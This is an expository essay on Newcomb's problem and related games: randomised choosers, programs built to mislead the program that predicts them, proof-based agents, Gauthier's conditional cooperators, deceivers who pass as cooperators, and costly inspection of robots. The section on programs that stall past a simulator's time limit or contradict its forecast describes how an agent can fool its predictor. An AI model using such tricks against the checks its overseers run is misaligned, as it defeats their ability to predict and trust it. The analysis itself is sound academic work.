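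Even with three runs and a majority vote, anyone who takes both boxes more than about once in 3,000 games does worse than a plain one-boxer. The two-coin plan, which gained $250 against a predictor that predicts the more likely act, averages only $844,000 here. The 8 cents is also no longer worth pursuing if there is more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the predictor makes only one run.

Neal admits that the gain "may seem underwhelming", but he only needs it to show that randomising can help. He also thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who necessarily makes a single choice. The extra money comes entirely from games in which they choose differently.

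A causal decision theorist can reach the same plan from inside the game. With three simulated choosers and one real one, the chance of being real is 1/4, so taking one box costs $250 on average. If the chooser is simulated, their choice matters only when the other two simulated choosers disagree. The difference between taking one box and taking both is therefore

(3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)M − (1/4)K,

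which is zero at Neal's value of *p*. If the others are even more likely to take one box, they almost never disagree and the chooser should take both. If they are slightly less likely to, the chooser should take one, so the plan is stable.

But the causal case for one-boxing is weaker than with a single run. If choosers expect all their copies to take both boxes, one dissenting vote changes nothing, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. That expectation is stable, because it leads every copy to take both boxes, and the real chooser gets only $1,000. This can't happen with a single run, because the one simulated chooser always decides what goes in the box.

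More runs make randomising more profitable, provided the predictor still goes by the majority. The same calculation gives these results.

| Number of runs | Best chance of taking both boxes | Average gain over always taking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,000 | $0.08 |
| 5 | About 1 in 172 | $3.87 |
| 101 | About 30% | About $287 |

The gain rises towards $500, the limit for a predictor that predicts the more likely act, but no finite number of runs can reproduce that predictor exactly. Cooper and colleagues prove that independent runs can produce only polynomial fill curves, which are smooth. Unless the predictor always fills the box or never does, the curve must also stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever *p* does, because someone who might make either choice could make the less likely one in every run, and the predictor can't distinguish that from a settled intention.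 They also prove that when the curve jumps, the best policy is sometimes one that causal decision theory can't support under any reasonable view of which copy the chooser might be.

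## Programs written to mislead the program that predicts them

When the chooser is a computer program, its author decides in advance what a predictor will find when it inspects the code. If the predictor is also a program and its code is public, the author can tailor the chooser to it. The obvious goal is a program that takes both boxes after this predictor has classified it as a one-boxer. Research on program equilibrium covers games between programs that read each other's source code, and Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviews a researcher in the field.

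One can write Newcomb's problem as a function, world(), that calls another function, agent(). world() calls agent() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again for the real choice, then returns the winnings. The first call is an exact simulation of the second, so if agent() receives the same input both times and uses no random numbers, both calls return the same choice. The winnings can then only be $1,000,000 or $1,000, no matter how clever agent()'s code is.

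A program written to mislead its predictor can succeed only if the predictor doesn't run it to the end. Many predictors don't, because the program may take longer to run than they have time for.

### A program that does the opposite

The classic way to defeat a predictor is with a do-the-opposite program, which contains the predictor's code and has access to its own. It runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the forecast, so any forecast the predictor makes is wrong. Much the same construction proves that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

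A program that does the opposite of what the predictor expects is always mispredicted, but not always in its favour. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the program takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor expects two-boxing, the program takes only the opaque box, which is empty, and gets nothing, whereas taking both boxes would have got it $1,000.

Let *y* be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing from a do-the-opposite program. The program then averages *y*(M + K). A simple one-boxer whom the predictor reads correctly gets M, so doing the opposite is better only if

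*y* > M/(M + K),

which is about 99.9 per cent with the usual sums. The predictor will be wrong about this program whatever it forecasts, so its designer loses no accuracy by having it forecast two-boxing every time. The program then gets nothing.

The program may also never finish running, because it runs the predictor, which may run the program, which runs the predictor again, and so on. For the prisoner's dilemma, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a program that avoids this regress. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Each nested simulation has some chance of ending without starting another, so the chain eventually stops.

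A Newcomb predictor could work in the same way, filling the box outright with probability ε and otherwise running the chooser and going by the result. Suppose ε is 1 per cent. A program that always one-boxes finds a full box every time, and one that always two-boxes averages $11,000. A do-the-opposite program runs its own copy of the predictor, with fresh random numbers, so it can't be sure of contradicting the forecast that the real predictor made. If *f* is the chance that the predictor fills the box for it, then

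*f* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *f*),

which gives *f* = 1/(2 − ε), or about 50.3 per cent. The program averages about $503,000. That is close to what an unpredictable two-boxer gets, and about half of what it could have had by always one-boxing.

### What the predictor does when it runs out of time

A time limit also stops the regress, but then the predictor needs a rule for programs it hasn't finished examining. Three predictors use different rules. The *lenient simulator* runs the chooser for at most T steps and fills the box if the chooser has one-boxed or hasn't finished. The *strict simulator* does the same but leaves the box empty if the chooser hasn't finished. The *proof searcher* looks through every proof up to a certain length, without running the chooser, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the chooser one-boxes.

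The table shows what four programs get from each predictor. The program in the last row does pointless arithmetic until the limit (T for the simulators) has passed, and then takes both boxes.

| Program | Lenient simulator | Strict simulator | Proof searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one-box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Always two-box** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Do the opposite** | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
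| **Compute past the limit, then two-box** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The do-the-opposite program can't finish within the T steps for which a simulator runs it, because it must first carry out the simulator's whole calculation, which includes running the do-the-opposite program. The simulator then applies its rule for unfinished programs. The lenient simulator fills the box, and the program computes this and takes both boxes. The strict simulator leaves the box empty, so the program takes only that box and gets nothing.

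A program can therefore profit by misleading a predictor. This is easy against the lenient simulator, because the program in the last row needs only a rough estimate of T and never has to compute the forecast. But the profit comes entirely from the predictor's rule for undecided cases. If the designer changes that rule from "fill" to "leave empty", stalling gains nothing and doing the opposite of the forecast costs $1,000 compared with always two-boxing.

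The strict rule also hurts slow one-boxers. A program that computes past the limit and then takes one box gets $1,000,000 from the lenient simulator and nothing from the strict one. Neither simulator can tell slow one-boxers from slow two-boxers, so for slow programs the rates *a* and *b* are both 1 under the lenient rule and both 0 under the strict rule. Anyone who writes a one-boxing program and expects a strict simulator should make sure the program chooses within the limit.

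### Why a sound proof searcher never errs in the chooser's favour

The proof searcher can do better with some slow programs, because a proof can be much shorter than the run it describes. Suppose a program counts to a trillion and then takes one box. Running it takes at least a trillion steps, but a short formal proof can show from the code that the count will end and the program will then take one box.

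Whether this predictor can make a favourable error depends on its axioms. A system of axioms is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If the proof searcher uses a sound system and fills the box, it has found a proof that the program one-boxes. The program therefore does one-box, so there is no favourable error.

The argument holds no matter how clever the program is or how much computing power it has, even if it knows every line of the predictor's code. The value of *b* is 0 for every chooser whose code determines its choice. The argument assumes that the predictor has the code that will actually run, and that the program doesn't base its decision on a hardware random-number generator, whose output can't be predicted from the code.

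The do-the-opposite program shows how the predictor can still be wrong. If the predictor found a proof that this program one-boxes, the program would take both boxes, and the proved statement would be false. A sound predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The program searches the same proofs and also finds none, which means the box is empty, so it one-boxes. The statement "This program one-boxes" is therefore true, and writing out the program's run step by step would prove it, but that proof is too long for the predictor to reach.

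All of the proof searcher's errors are of this unfavourable kind, and in practice it might make many of them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes, about proof-based programs in the prisoner's dilemma, that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. So the opaque box could well be empty every time for a neural network that always took one box. To get the million from a predictor like this, a program has to one-box and be simple enough for the predictor to prove that it will.

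### The limits of any predictor

Discussions of Newcomb's problem sometimes replace Omega with a skilled psychologist who is right about people 65 per cent of the time. One objection is that nobody could be right that often about every possible agent. If the psychologist could, she could also predict herself and then deliberately do the opposite of what she had predicted.

The objection is correct about every *possible* agent, and the highest accuracy a predictor can guarantee against all of them is 50 per cent. Suppose a predictor uses random numbers and predicts with probability *q* that a certain program will one-box. If the program can compute *q*, it can always choose whichever act is less likely to be predicted, so the predictor will be right about it at most half the time. A predictor that tosses a fair coin reaches this limit, because it is right half the time about every agent.

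This doesn't rule out the psychologist, whose 65 per cent is an average over the people she meets. Few of them could work out what she had predicted, and fewer would want to contradict it at their own expense. A predictor can also be right about every program that runs for less time than it does. Both simulators in the table are right about every program that chooses within T steps, and they get the do-the-opposite program wrong only because it takes longer. To contradict a simulator, a program must do more computing than the simulator.

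### A chooser that can work out the forecast

Extra computing power can also hurt a chooser that isn't designed to contradict the predictor. Gary Drescher suggested such a case, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wrote it up in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*. It is usually called "agent simulates predictor".

The chooser in this problem has much more computing power than the predictor, enough to run the predictor's calculation before choosing. The predictor can't run the chooser, but it can reason about the chooser's code in general terms. If the chooser works out the forecast first, it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. By the dominance argument, it then takes both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty.

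The predictor can reproduce this reasoning without running any of the chooser's long calculations. It only has to establish that the chooser will treat the forecast as fixed and take the extra $1,000. It then predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the chooser gets only $1,000. A weaker program that couldn't work out the forecast might have one-boxed and won the million.

The chooser is right about the forecast, and the predictor is right about the chooser. The story is consistent, although some readers have objected that the forecast can't both respond to the chooser when the predictor makes it and stay fixed when the chooser thinks about it. Both conditions hold if the box is empty and the program two-boxes. But the chooser overlooks that the predictor would have forecast differently if the chooser were set to respond differently.

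In a decision that involves nobody else, extra computing power can't hurt, because the chooser can leave it unused. Here it hurts because the predictor responds to how the chooser will use it. The chooser is in much the same position as someone who can see into both boxes, where functional and updateless decision theory recommend one-boxing. Writing a program that follows this recommendation is harder, because the program has to evaluate acts it won't perform. Its code already settles which act it will perform, so it isn't obvious what "if I took one box" should mean in its calculations.

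### Two searches for proofs

*Agent Simulates Predictor*, LessWrong's index page for the problem, lists later posts by contributors such as orthonormal, Vladimir Nesov, Abram Demski and Chris Leong. Two results from this discussion formalise the problem by modelling both the chooser and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. The chooser gets the million in only one of them.

The results use two standard systems of axioms. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) consists of basic axioms about the whole numbers, and can describe the run of any program step by step. *ZFC* consists of the usual axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC is the stronger system, and it can prove that PA is sound, but PA can't prove that ZFC is sound.

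The chooser works the same way in both results. It looks for a proof that one of its two acts would bring $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act it finds such a proof for, and takes both boxes if it never finds one. The predictor looks for a proof that the chooser will one-box or that it will two-box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

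| | Chooser searches | Predictor searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooser has stronger axioms** | ZFC, up to a length limit | PA, with no limit | Chooser one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| **Predictor has stronger axioms** | PA, with a much longer search | ZFC, up to a length limit | Chooser two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the chooser has the stronger axioms, its search is limited, so it is certain to finish. PA can therefore prove whatever the chooser does by going through its run step by step. ZFC can also prove that PA never proves anything false. So ZFC has a short proof that the chooser one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box.

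If its limit is large enough, the chooser finds this proof and concludes that one-boxing would bring $1,000,000. It doesn't find a proof that two-boxing would bring $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, the predictor would discover this and leave the opaque box empty, and the chooser would get $1,000. The proof would then have established a false statement about the outcome of a calculation, which can't happen if ZFC is consistent. So the chooser takes only the opaque box, and the predictor fills it. The predictor's search is too long for the chooser to reproduce, so the chooser relies on a proof that the forecast will match its choice.

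When the predictor has the stronger axioms, its search is the limited one, so the chooser can go through all of it and calculate what is in the box. The chooser can't prove that the predictor is reliable, because PA can't prove that ZFC is sound. It takes both boxes in either case, because the highest sum it can prove it will get comes from two-boxing, and is $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. ZFC has a short proof that the chooser will two-box, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty.

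One could defend the chooser in this second result, because its axioms gave it no reason to trust the predictor. But its conclusion about one-boxing is still worrying. It proves that one-boxing would pay nothing, and never proves that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000, although a program that simply took one box would have received the million.

The two results show that a chooser can be "more powerful" by having stronger axioms or by searching longer. It does well with stronger axioms and a shorter search, and badly with weaker axioms and a longer search. Stronger axioms let it deduce that the forecast depends on what it does, while with a longer search it learns the forecast before it has decided.

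### Deciding before computing the forecast

A natural remedy is to settle on one-boxing before working out the forecast. A comment on *Predictable Exploration*, a post about how programs can learn the value of acting predictably, examines this with a chooser that uses PA and a predictor that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The chooser has far more time than the predictor. If it deliberately used only a small part of that time, it could reason that if it one-boxes now, there will be a short proof of this for the predictor to find. It would then one-box and get the million, without needing to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound.

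But the same chooser may need its full computing time for other problems, so it would have to recognise the problems in which it should stop early. There would have to be a moment when it could prove both that the predictor can still follow a decision made now and that the predictor's forecasts are sound, so that waiting could never bring money from both boxes. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that such a moment exists for a program that relies on proofs, because a system of axioms is limited in what it can prove about its own proofs.

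Programs that work with probabilities have more options. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will do, and improves them as it runs. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes running one in two stages. After a short run, the chooser selects a *policy*, which is a rule for turning later beliefs into an act. The chooser then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the resulting beliefs.

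If the first stage is short enough, even a weak predictor can reproduce it and determine which policy the chooser selected. The forecast then depends on the policy, so the best policy is to one-box predictably. The chooser may work out the forecast in the second stage, but by then it has settled how it will respond. It can still use its computing power for anything except changing that response.

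Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it thinks the chooser is at least 95 per cent likely to one-box. Against this predictor, the chooser can one-box with a probability just above the cutoff and, with the usual sums, gain nearly $50 more on average than by always one-boxing. The reason is the same as for the $250 gained by using two coins against a predictor that predicted whichever act was likelier. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the chooser will one-box, the chooser does best by always one-boxing.

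Demski calls this method "just a dirty trick". The method depends on how long the first stage lasts, and he offers no principle for choosing that length. If the chooser selects a policy too soon, its beliefs will be too chaotic for a sensible choice, but if it waits too long, it will already know the forecast. His results cover only how the chooser eventually behaves as it meets larger and larger versions of the problem, and shortening the first stage delays that behaviour. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the chooser could look for problems of this kind at the start and decide immediately. Demski answered that its beliefs wouldn't yet be good enough to recognise them. Another commenter, Martín Soto, argued that no general solution exists, because a chooser can't know exactly which information to avoid without already having thought about it.

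A program would also need a way to discover that being predictable helps. The usual way to learn what an act leads to is to try it at random from time to time. *Predictable Exploration* points out that this only reveals what happens when the act is unpredictable. In Newcomb's problem, the million comes from being expected to one-box, so a program that occasionally one-boxes at random, unforeseen, finds the opaque box empty and wrongly learns that one-boxing doesn't help. The post suggests trying out whole policies and choosing which ones to try in the short first stage, where other programs can foresee the choice.

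### Contradiction as a safeguard

Nesov puts the do-the-opposite program to a different use. What he calls the diagonal method adds a check to the chooser's code. The chooser looks for a proof, within a certain number of steps, of which act it will perform, and if it finds one, it performs a different act. If its axioms are sound, it never finds such a proof, because acting differently would make the proven statement false. The instruction to act differently is therefore never carried out, but including it guarantees that the chooser won't deduce its own decision too soon.

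The chooser needs this protection because, in formal logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Once a program has proved that it won't one-box, it can prove that if it one-boxes it gets nothing, or a million, or any other sum. A program that proved "if I one-box, I get nothing" and "if I two-box, I get $1,000" early in its search would take both boxes, which would make both statements true. Keeping the decision unprovable until the end of the search prevents this.

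Nesov's suggestion for "agent simulates predictor" is to protect the *forecast* in the same way. The weak predictor looks for a proof that the chooser one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it doesn't find one. The chooser spends a limited number of steps checking whether the predictor will predict one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds that the predictor will. A sound predictor predicts one-boxing only if the chooser one-boxes, so the chooser can't find this out within those steps. It then has to decide without knowing the forecast, and the decision may be simple enough for the predictor to foresee. In that case, a program written to contradict its predictor would help the predictor to be right. Nesov presents this as a possible patch and doesn't prove that it works.

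A more basic doubt is whether a predictor much weaker than the chooser could be reliable at all. A chooser with enough extra computing power can always run the predictor and do the opposite, so it makes little sense to assume both that the chooser is far stronger and that the predictor is right even the first time they meet. The reply is that being able to make the predictor fail isn't a reason to do it. If the predictor's errors leave the box empty, a chooser that does the opposite of what was predicted loses the million, so there's no need to assume that a program built to win money would do this.

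The doubt is stronger when applied to what the chooser knows. A program that starts out knowing nothing has to learn from experience that its predictor is reliable. Over many rounds it could learn that the box is full whenever it avoids long calculations and one-boxes. It would then one-box for ordinary causal reasons, because avoiding long calculations makes it easier to predict in each round. This explanation works only if the predictor examines the program's state at the start of each round. If the predictor only learns from earlier rounds, one-boxing helps through its effect on later rounds, and a chooser that gives little weight to later rounds should take both boxes now.

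### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem as a fair test of decision theories, arguing that the predictor responds only to the decision it expects, not to how the chooser reaches it. Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* raises the worry that this defence fails when the predictor is weak. Such a predictor can foresee the choice only if the chooser's algorithm is simple enough, so the algorithm matters as well as the decision. Of two programs that both one-box, one may get $1,000,000 and the other nothing, as happens with quick and slow one-boxers under the strict simulator.

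One reply to Leong uses a long sequence of such problems, each with more computing power available than the last. In the later ones, both the chooser and the predictor can work out everything that happened earlier. If the predictor is a logical inductor and the chooser keeps to one policy, the predictor will eventually learn that policy, whatever the source code looks like. The problem then looks fair again, because only the policy matters in the end.

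This works for the sequence as a whole, but it doesn't help a complicated one-boxer in the early rounds, or in a problem that comes up only once. It also makes the problem more like one about reputation, which Neal deliberately excluded. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), jaek counts the line between fair and unfair problems among the biggest open questions in decision theory, and is particularly doubtful about problems in which other agents can read the chooser's source code. An author who has to submit a program to such a predictor doesn't have to settle that question, because a short program that visibly takes one box gets the million from all three predictors in the table, whether or not they are fair to longer programs.

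## Cooperators who can be recognised and defectors who pass for them

A wrong prediction damages a Newcomb predictor's record but does it no other harm. When two people try to predict each other's choices before a prisoner's dilemma, each is both chooser and predictor, and a wrong guess can leave the person who makes it worse off. The philosopher David Gauthier based much of his theory of morality on encounters like this.

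In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) starts from the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why people should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more. Gauthier answers by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser*, or defector, always does whatever brings the most personal benefit, and so always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser*, or conditional cooperator, gives up some of that benefit for the sake of a fair outcome that is better for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, conditional cooperators cooperate with people who seem to share their disposition and defect against everyone else. Gauthier argues that they can expect to do better than defectors, provided people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough.

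### When cooperating pays

In Gauthier's illustrative payoffs, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 2/3 each, and two defectors get 1/3 each. People meet once and have no reputation to protect. Three numbers describe the population:

- *p* is the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise a defector, who then exploits them.
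- *r* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

In every other meeting both people defect and get 1/3. Conditional cooperators gain a further 1/3 when they meet and recognise one of their own, and lose 1/3 when a defector fools them, so they expect

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A defector gains 2/3 by fooling a conditional cooperator and otherwise gets 1/3, so a defector expects

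1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Conditional cooperators do better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of conditional cooperators | *p* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 times *q* |
| 25% | 5 times *q* |
| 50% | 3 times *q* |
| 75% | 2.33 times *q* |
| Almost everyone | 2 times *q* |

In an evenly divided population with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a conditional cooperator has an expected payoff of 0.433 and a defector 0.4. If *q* rises to 0.3, the cooperator's expected payoff falls to 0.417 and the defector's rises to 0.433.

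Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, gives the argument in words. People are "translucent" if others have a reasonably good chance of identifying their type. A translucent person is more likely to be taken for a conditional cooperator if they really are one, and so gets more chances to cooperate. But the formula shows that, with these payoffs, conditional cooperators must win cooperation from one another more than twice as often as defectors trick them into it, even when defectors are very rare.

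Gauthier's payoffs are also those of a Newcomb problem in which M is 2/3 and K is 1/3. If someone always cooperated and their partners responded only to what they expected that person to do, *a* − *b* would have to exceed K/M, which is 1/2, for cooperation to pay. Conditional cooperators need a smaller gap. When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1 are enough, because those who don't recognise each other defect and still get 1/3.

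### When one cooperator trusts and the other doesn't

Gauthier's model leaves out meetings between two conditional cooperators in which only one trusts the other, and the one who doesn't trust defects. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) extends the argument to cover this accidental exploitation.

A simple calculation shows how it can matter. Suppose each conditional cooperator judges independently, trusting another conditional cooperator with probability *a* and a defector with probability *b*. When two of them meet, each can expect (1 + *a*)/3. Working through the same comparison as before gives

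*a*/*b* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

The threshold is the same, but *a* is easier to achieve than *p*, because *p* requires both people to judge correctly. If each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the other, *p* is only 0.64. Accidental exploitation therefore strengthens the case for cooperating here, because one person gets 1 and the other gets 0, an average of 1/2, while two people who distrust each other get only 1/3 each. If the reward for exploiting someone were smaller, accidental exploitation could weaken the case.

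Franssen objects, more seriously, that the argument fails when treated as a strategic choice. It may apply only to one person entering a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. The formula treats *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. With *p* four times *q*, newcomers have a reason to become conditional cooperators if more than a third of the population already are, and a reason to defect if fewer are. A population made up entirely of either type would therefore tend to stay that way.

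### Cooperators who accept unfair terms

Koons thinks the argument so far shows that being trustworthy can be to one's advantage, but not that being just is. A just person also insists on a fair share. Gauthier recommends *narrow compliance*, which means cooperating only on terms at least fair to oneself. *Broadly compliant* people accept any terms that leave them better off than they would be without cooperation. If everyone were broadly compliant, other people could gain by demanding most of the benefits.

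Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman noticed a problem with this, which Koons sets out in a series of small games. Narrow compliers discourage greed by refusing to deal with greedy people. Broad compliers benefit from this without helping, and can still deal with the greedy. In one game, a narrow complier who meets one greedy partner and one broadly compliant partner gets 2, and a broad complier in the same position gets 3. Each person therefore does at least as well by being broad, although everyone may be worse off if they all are.

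Koons would shut out the free riders too. His cooperators deal only with people who insist on fair terms and who themselves deal only with people of the same kind, and so on without end. Anyone who becomes broadly compliant then loses these partners. Peter Danielson had proposed a milder rule, which shuts out broad compliers but accepts people who deal with them. Koons argues that this rule fails because those people are also free riders.

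This repairs the incentives, but it makes potential partners much harder to judge. In Gauthier's basic model, cooperators need only know whether someone will keep an agreement. Koons's cooperators also need to know whom that person would accept as a partner, and whom those people would accept. If they often get this wrong, they will turn away many people who would have dealt with them fairly.

### The best disposition may be a false one

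Gauthier compares an honest cooperator with an ordinary defector, but someone could also seem like a conditional cooperator and then defect. Sayre-McCord (1989) presses this objection in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point about threats. People could benefit from being disposed to carry out their threats, but they would benefit more from only appearing to be.

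Suppose conditional cooperators trust a particular defector with probability *x*. In Gauthier's model, that defector expects a payoff of 1/3 + 2*rx*/3, of which 2*rx*/3 comes from being mistaken for a cooperator. The table again uses an evenly divided population with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2.

| Person | Chance that a conditional cooperator cooperates with them | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defector | 20% | 0.400 |
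| Conditional cooperator | 80% | 0.433 |
| Unpredictable defector | 50% | 0.500 |
| Defector who passes as a cooperator | 80% | 0.600 |

A defector does better than the conditional cooperators if it fools them more than 30 per cent of the time. It therefore only has to be unpredictable, not misleading in the strict sense. With Newcomb's usual sums, an unpredictable two-boxer does far worse than a predictable one-boxer, because K is then only a thousandth of M, rather than half of M as it is here.

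The defector who passes as a cooperator is the counterpart of the two-boxer with a one-boxer's record. But this defector takes the extra money from another person, and if many people do the same, *q* rises until cooperating no longer pays. Conditional cooperators then start to defect, so passing as a cooperator no longer brings in extra money.

The usual reply to Sayre-McCord's objection is that a convincing imitation takes effort. In the example, before that effort is counted, imitation earns 0.167 more per encounter than real cooperation, a quarter of what each person gets when both cooperate. Someone would therefore do better as a conditional cooperator if the effort lowered their payoff by more than 0.167 per encounter. This threshold is higher when cooperators are more common, because there are more people to fool, and it is 0.247 if 90 per cent of the population cooperate conditionally.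 Someone who spends years learning to seem honest can spread the effort over many later encounters, while someone who has to suppress signs of guilt must make the effort each time.

Even a person who can't fake the disposition may wonder whether to act on it once the other person has decided to cooperate. Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. Parfit disagrees, arguing that it can be rational to make yourself trustworthy but irrational to do what a trustworthy person would do. His view is easier to accept for threats, since a reputation for carrying them out may be useful, but carrying out a threat that has failed may hurt everyone. Parfit adds that different dispositions can be in a person's interests at different times, which makes Gauthier's view hard to state.

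One-boxers and two-boxers have the same disagreement about whether to evaluate the disposition or the act. Gauthier's formula can't settle it because it compares only what people with each disposition can expect to get.

### Signals that are hard to fake

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested where such dispositions might come from and why they might be hard to imitate. People who feel guilt or sympathy will sometimes keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. These emotions also affect the face, voice and posture in ways that are difficult to control, so they can both make someone trustworthy and help others to see it. Defectors would benefit from copying the signs without having the feelings, so how well cooperators do depends on how reliable the signs are and how much effort it takes to read them.

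The effort of checking can keep both types in the population. Suppose that a cooperator can make a check that reliably leads to another cooperator but lowers their payoff by 1/6 on Gauthier's scale. A cooperator who checks gets 2/3 − 1/6, or 1/2, while one who trusts the first person they meet gets 2*h*/3 on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators. These are equal when *h* is 75 per cent.

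If more than 75 per cent of people cooperate, checking isn't worthwhile, so everyone is trusting. Defectors then do better than cooperators and become more common. If fewer than 75 per cent cooperate, checking is worthwhile. Defectors are then left with each other and get only 1/3, so cooperators become more common. The population therefore tends to return to the same mixture. In Gauthier's model, accuracy is fixed and either type can take over. Here, cooperators become less careful as they become more common, which allows defectors to persist.

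The signs may also change. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between the ability to read other people and the ability to manipulate them. Each ability might have to keep improving just to match the other, but either could gain an advantage. Frank's argument holds only if the ability to read people doesn't fall too far behind. Emotions are hard to fake today, which is some evidence that it hasn't, though people who fake them well are also the hardest to notice.

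### Testing whether people can tell

Frank tested the idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment they published in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Strangers talked in small groups, then each privately played a prisoner's dilemma with every other member of the group and predicted what that person would do. Their predictions were better than chance.

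Predictions that are better than chance don't necessarily make cooperation worthwhile. If 75 per cent of people cooperate, anyone can be right 75 per cent of the time by always predicting cooperation. Similarly, the lazy predictor in Newcomb's problem could be 99 per cent accurate without looking at anyone. A fair test must compare the predictions' accuracy with that base rate.

Even when people predict better than the base rate, defectors may do better than conditional cooperators. Suppose that people expect cooperation from 90 per cent of cooperators and 50 per cent of defectors. If 75 per cent cooperate, these predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, five points better than always predicting cooperation. But *a*/*b* is only 1.8, and with Gauthier's payoffs and independent judgements it needs to be above 2.33, so defectors still do better. To test Gauthier's argument, an experiment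 has to report how often people trust cooperators and how often they trust defectors, as well as how often they are right.

A short conversation may also reveal facts about a person's background that help predict their behaviour. Frank, Gilovich and Regan investigated whether learning economists' usual model of self-interest makes people behave more selfishly in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). If it does, it would help a potential partner to know that a stranger had studied economics. But a defector could easily withhold this evidence, since it is easier to keep quiet about a degree than to hide a guilty expression.

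### Paying to inspect a robot

Someone who sends a program to act for them can offer better evidence of how they will act than a facial expression, because a partner can examine the program. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when examining the program costs money and the program can choose at random.

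In the main example, Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. She can decline or lend the robot $100,000. If she lends the money, the robot can either make $40,000 in profit and split it equally with her, or steal the loan.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | Alice +$20,000, Bob +$20,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bob +$100,000 |
| **Alice walks out** | $0 each | $0 each |

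Without an inspection, Bob never does worse by sending a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and neither gets anything. Suppose she can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish between a simulation that reveals exactly what the robot will do and one that reveals only the odds that it will cooperate.

The exact kind makes cooperation possible, though not certain. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, Alice would save $2,000 by trusting it without checking, and Bob would then be tempted to send one that defects. In one *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of strategies that neither player can gain by changing alone), Bob's robot defects 2 per cent of the time, and Alice checks it 80 per cent of the time and trusts it blindly otherwise. At those rates, the $2,000 cost of checking equals the average loss it prevents. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

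Bob's robot occasionally defects when Alice hasn't checked, and takes $100,000. This error is in Bob's favour, but it doesn't raise his average. A robot that defects gets the $100,000 one time in five and nothing otherwise, which averages $20,000, the same amount a robot that cooperates earns every time.

### How knowing only the odds destroys trust

An inspection may reveal that a robot uses a random-number generator, and with what odds, but not which number will come up. Suppose Bob intends to send a robot that always cooperates. He could instead make it cooperate 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after checking, because she would expect to make $18,800. Some lower rates would also be acceptable to her.

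| Robot's chance of cooperating | Alice's average if she trusts | Alice's average after paying for the check | Bob's average if she trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| 99% | $18,800 | $16,800 | $20,800 |
| 85% | $2,000 | $0 | $32,000 |
| 83.3% | $0 | −$2,000 | $33,333 |

At 85 per cent, Alice only just recovers the cost of checking. Bob can go lower still, because once Alice has paid the $2,000, it is gone whether or not she trusts the robot. She should then trust it if the average return from doing so is positive, which is the case above 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she also trusts it when the average return is exactly zero.

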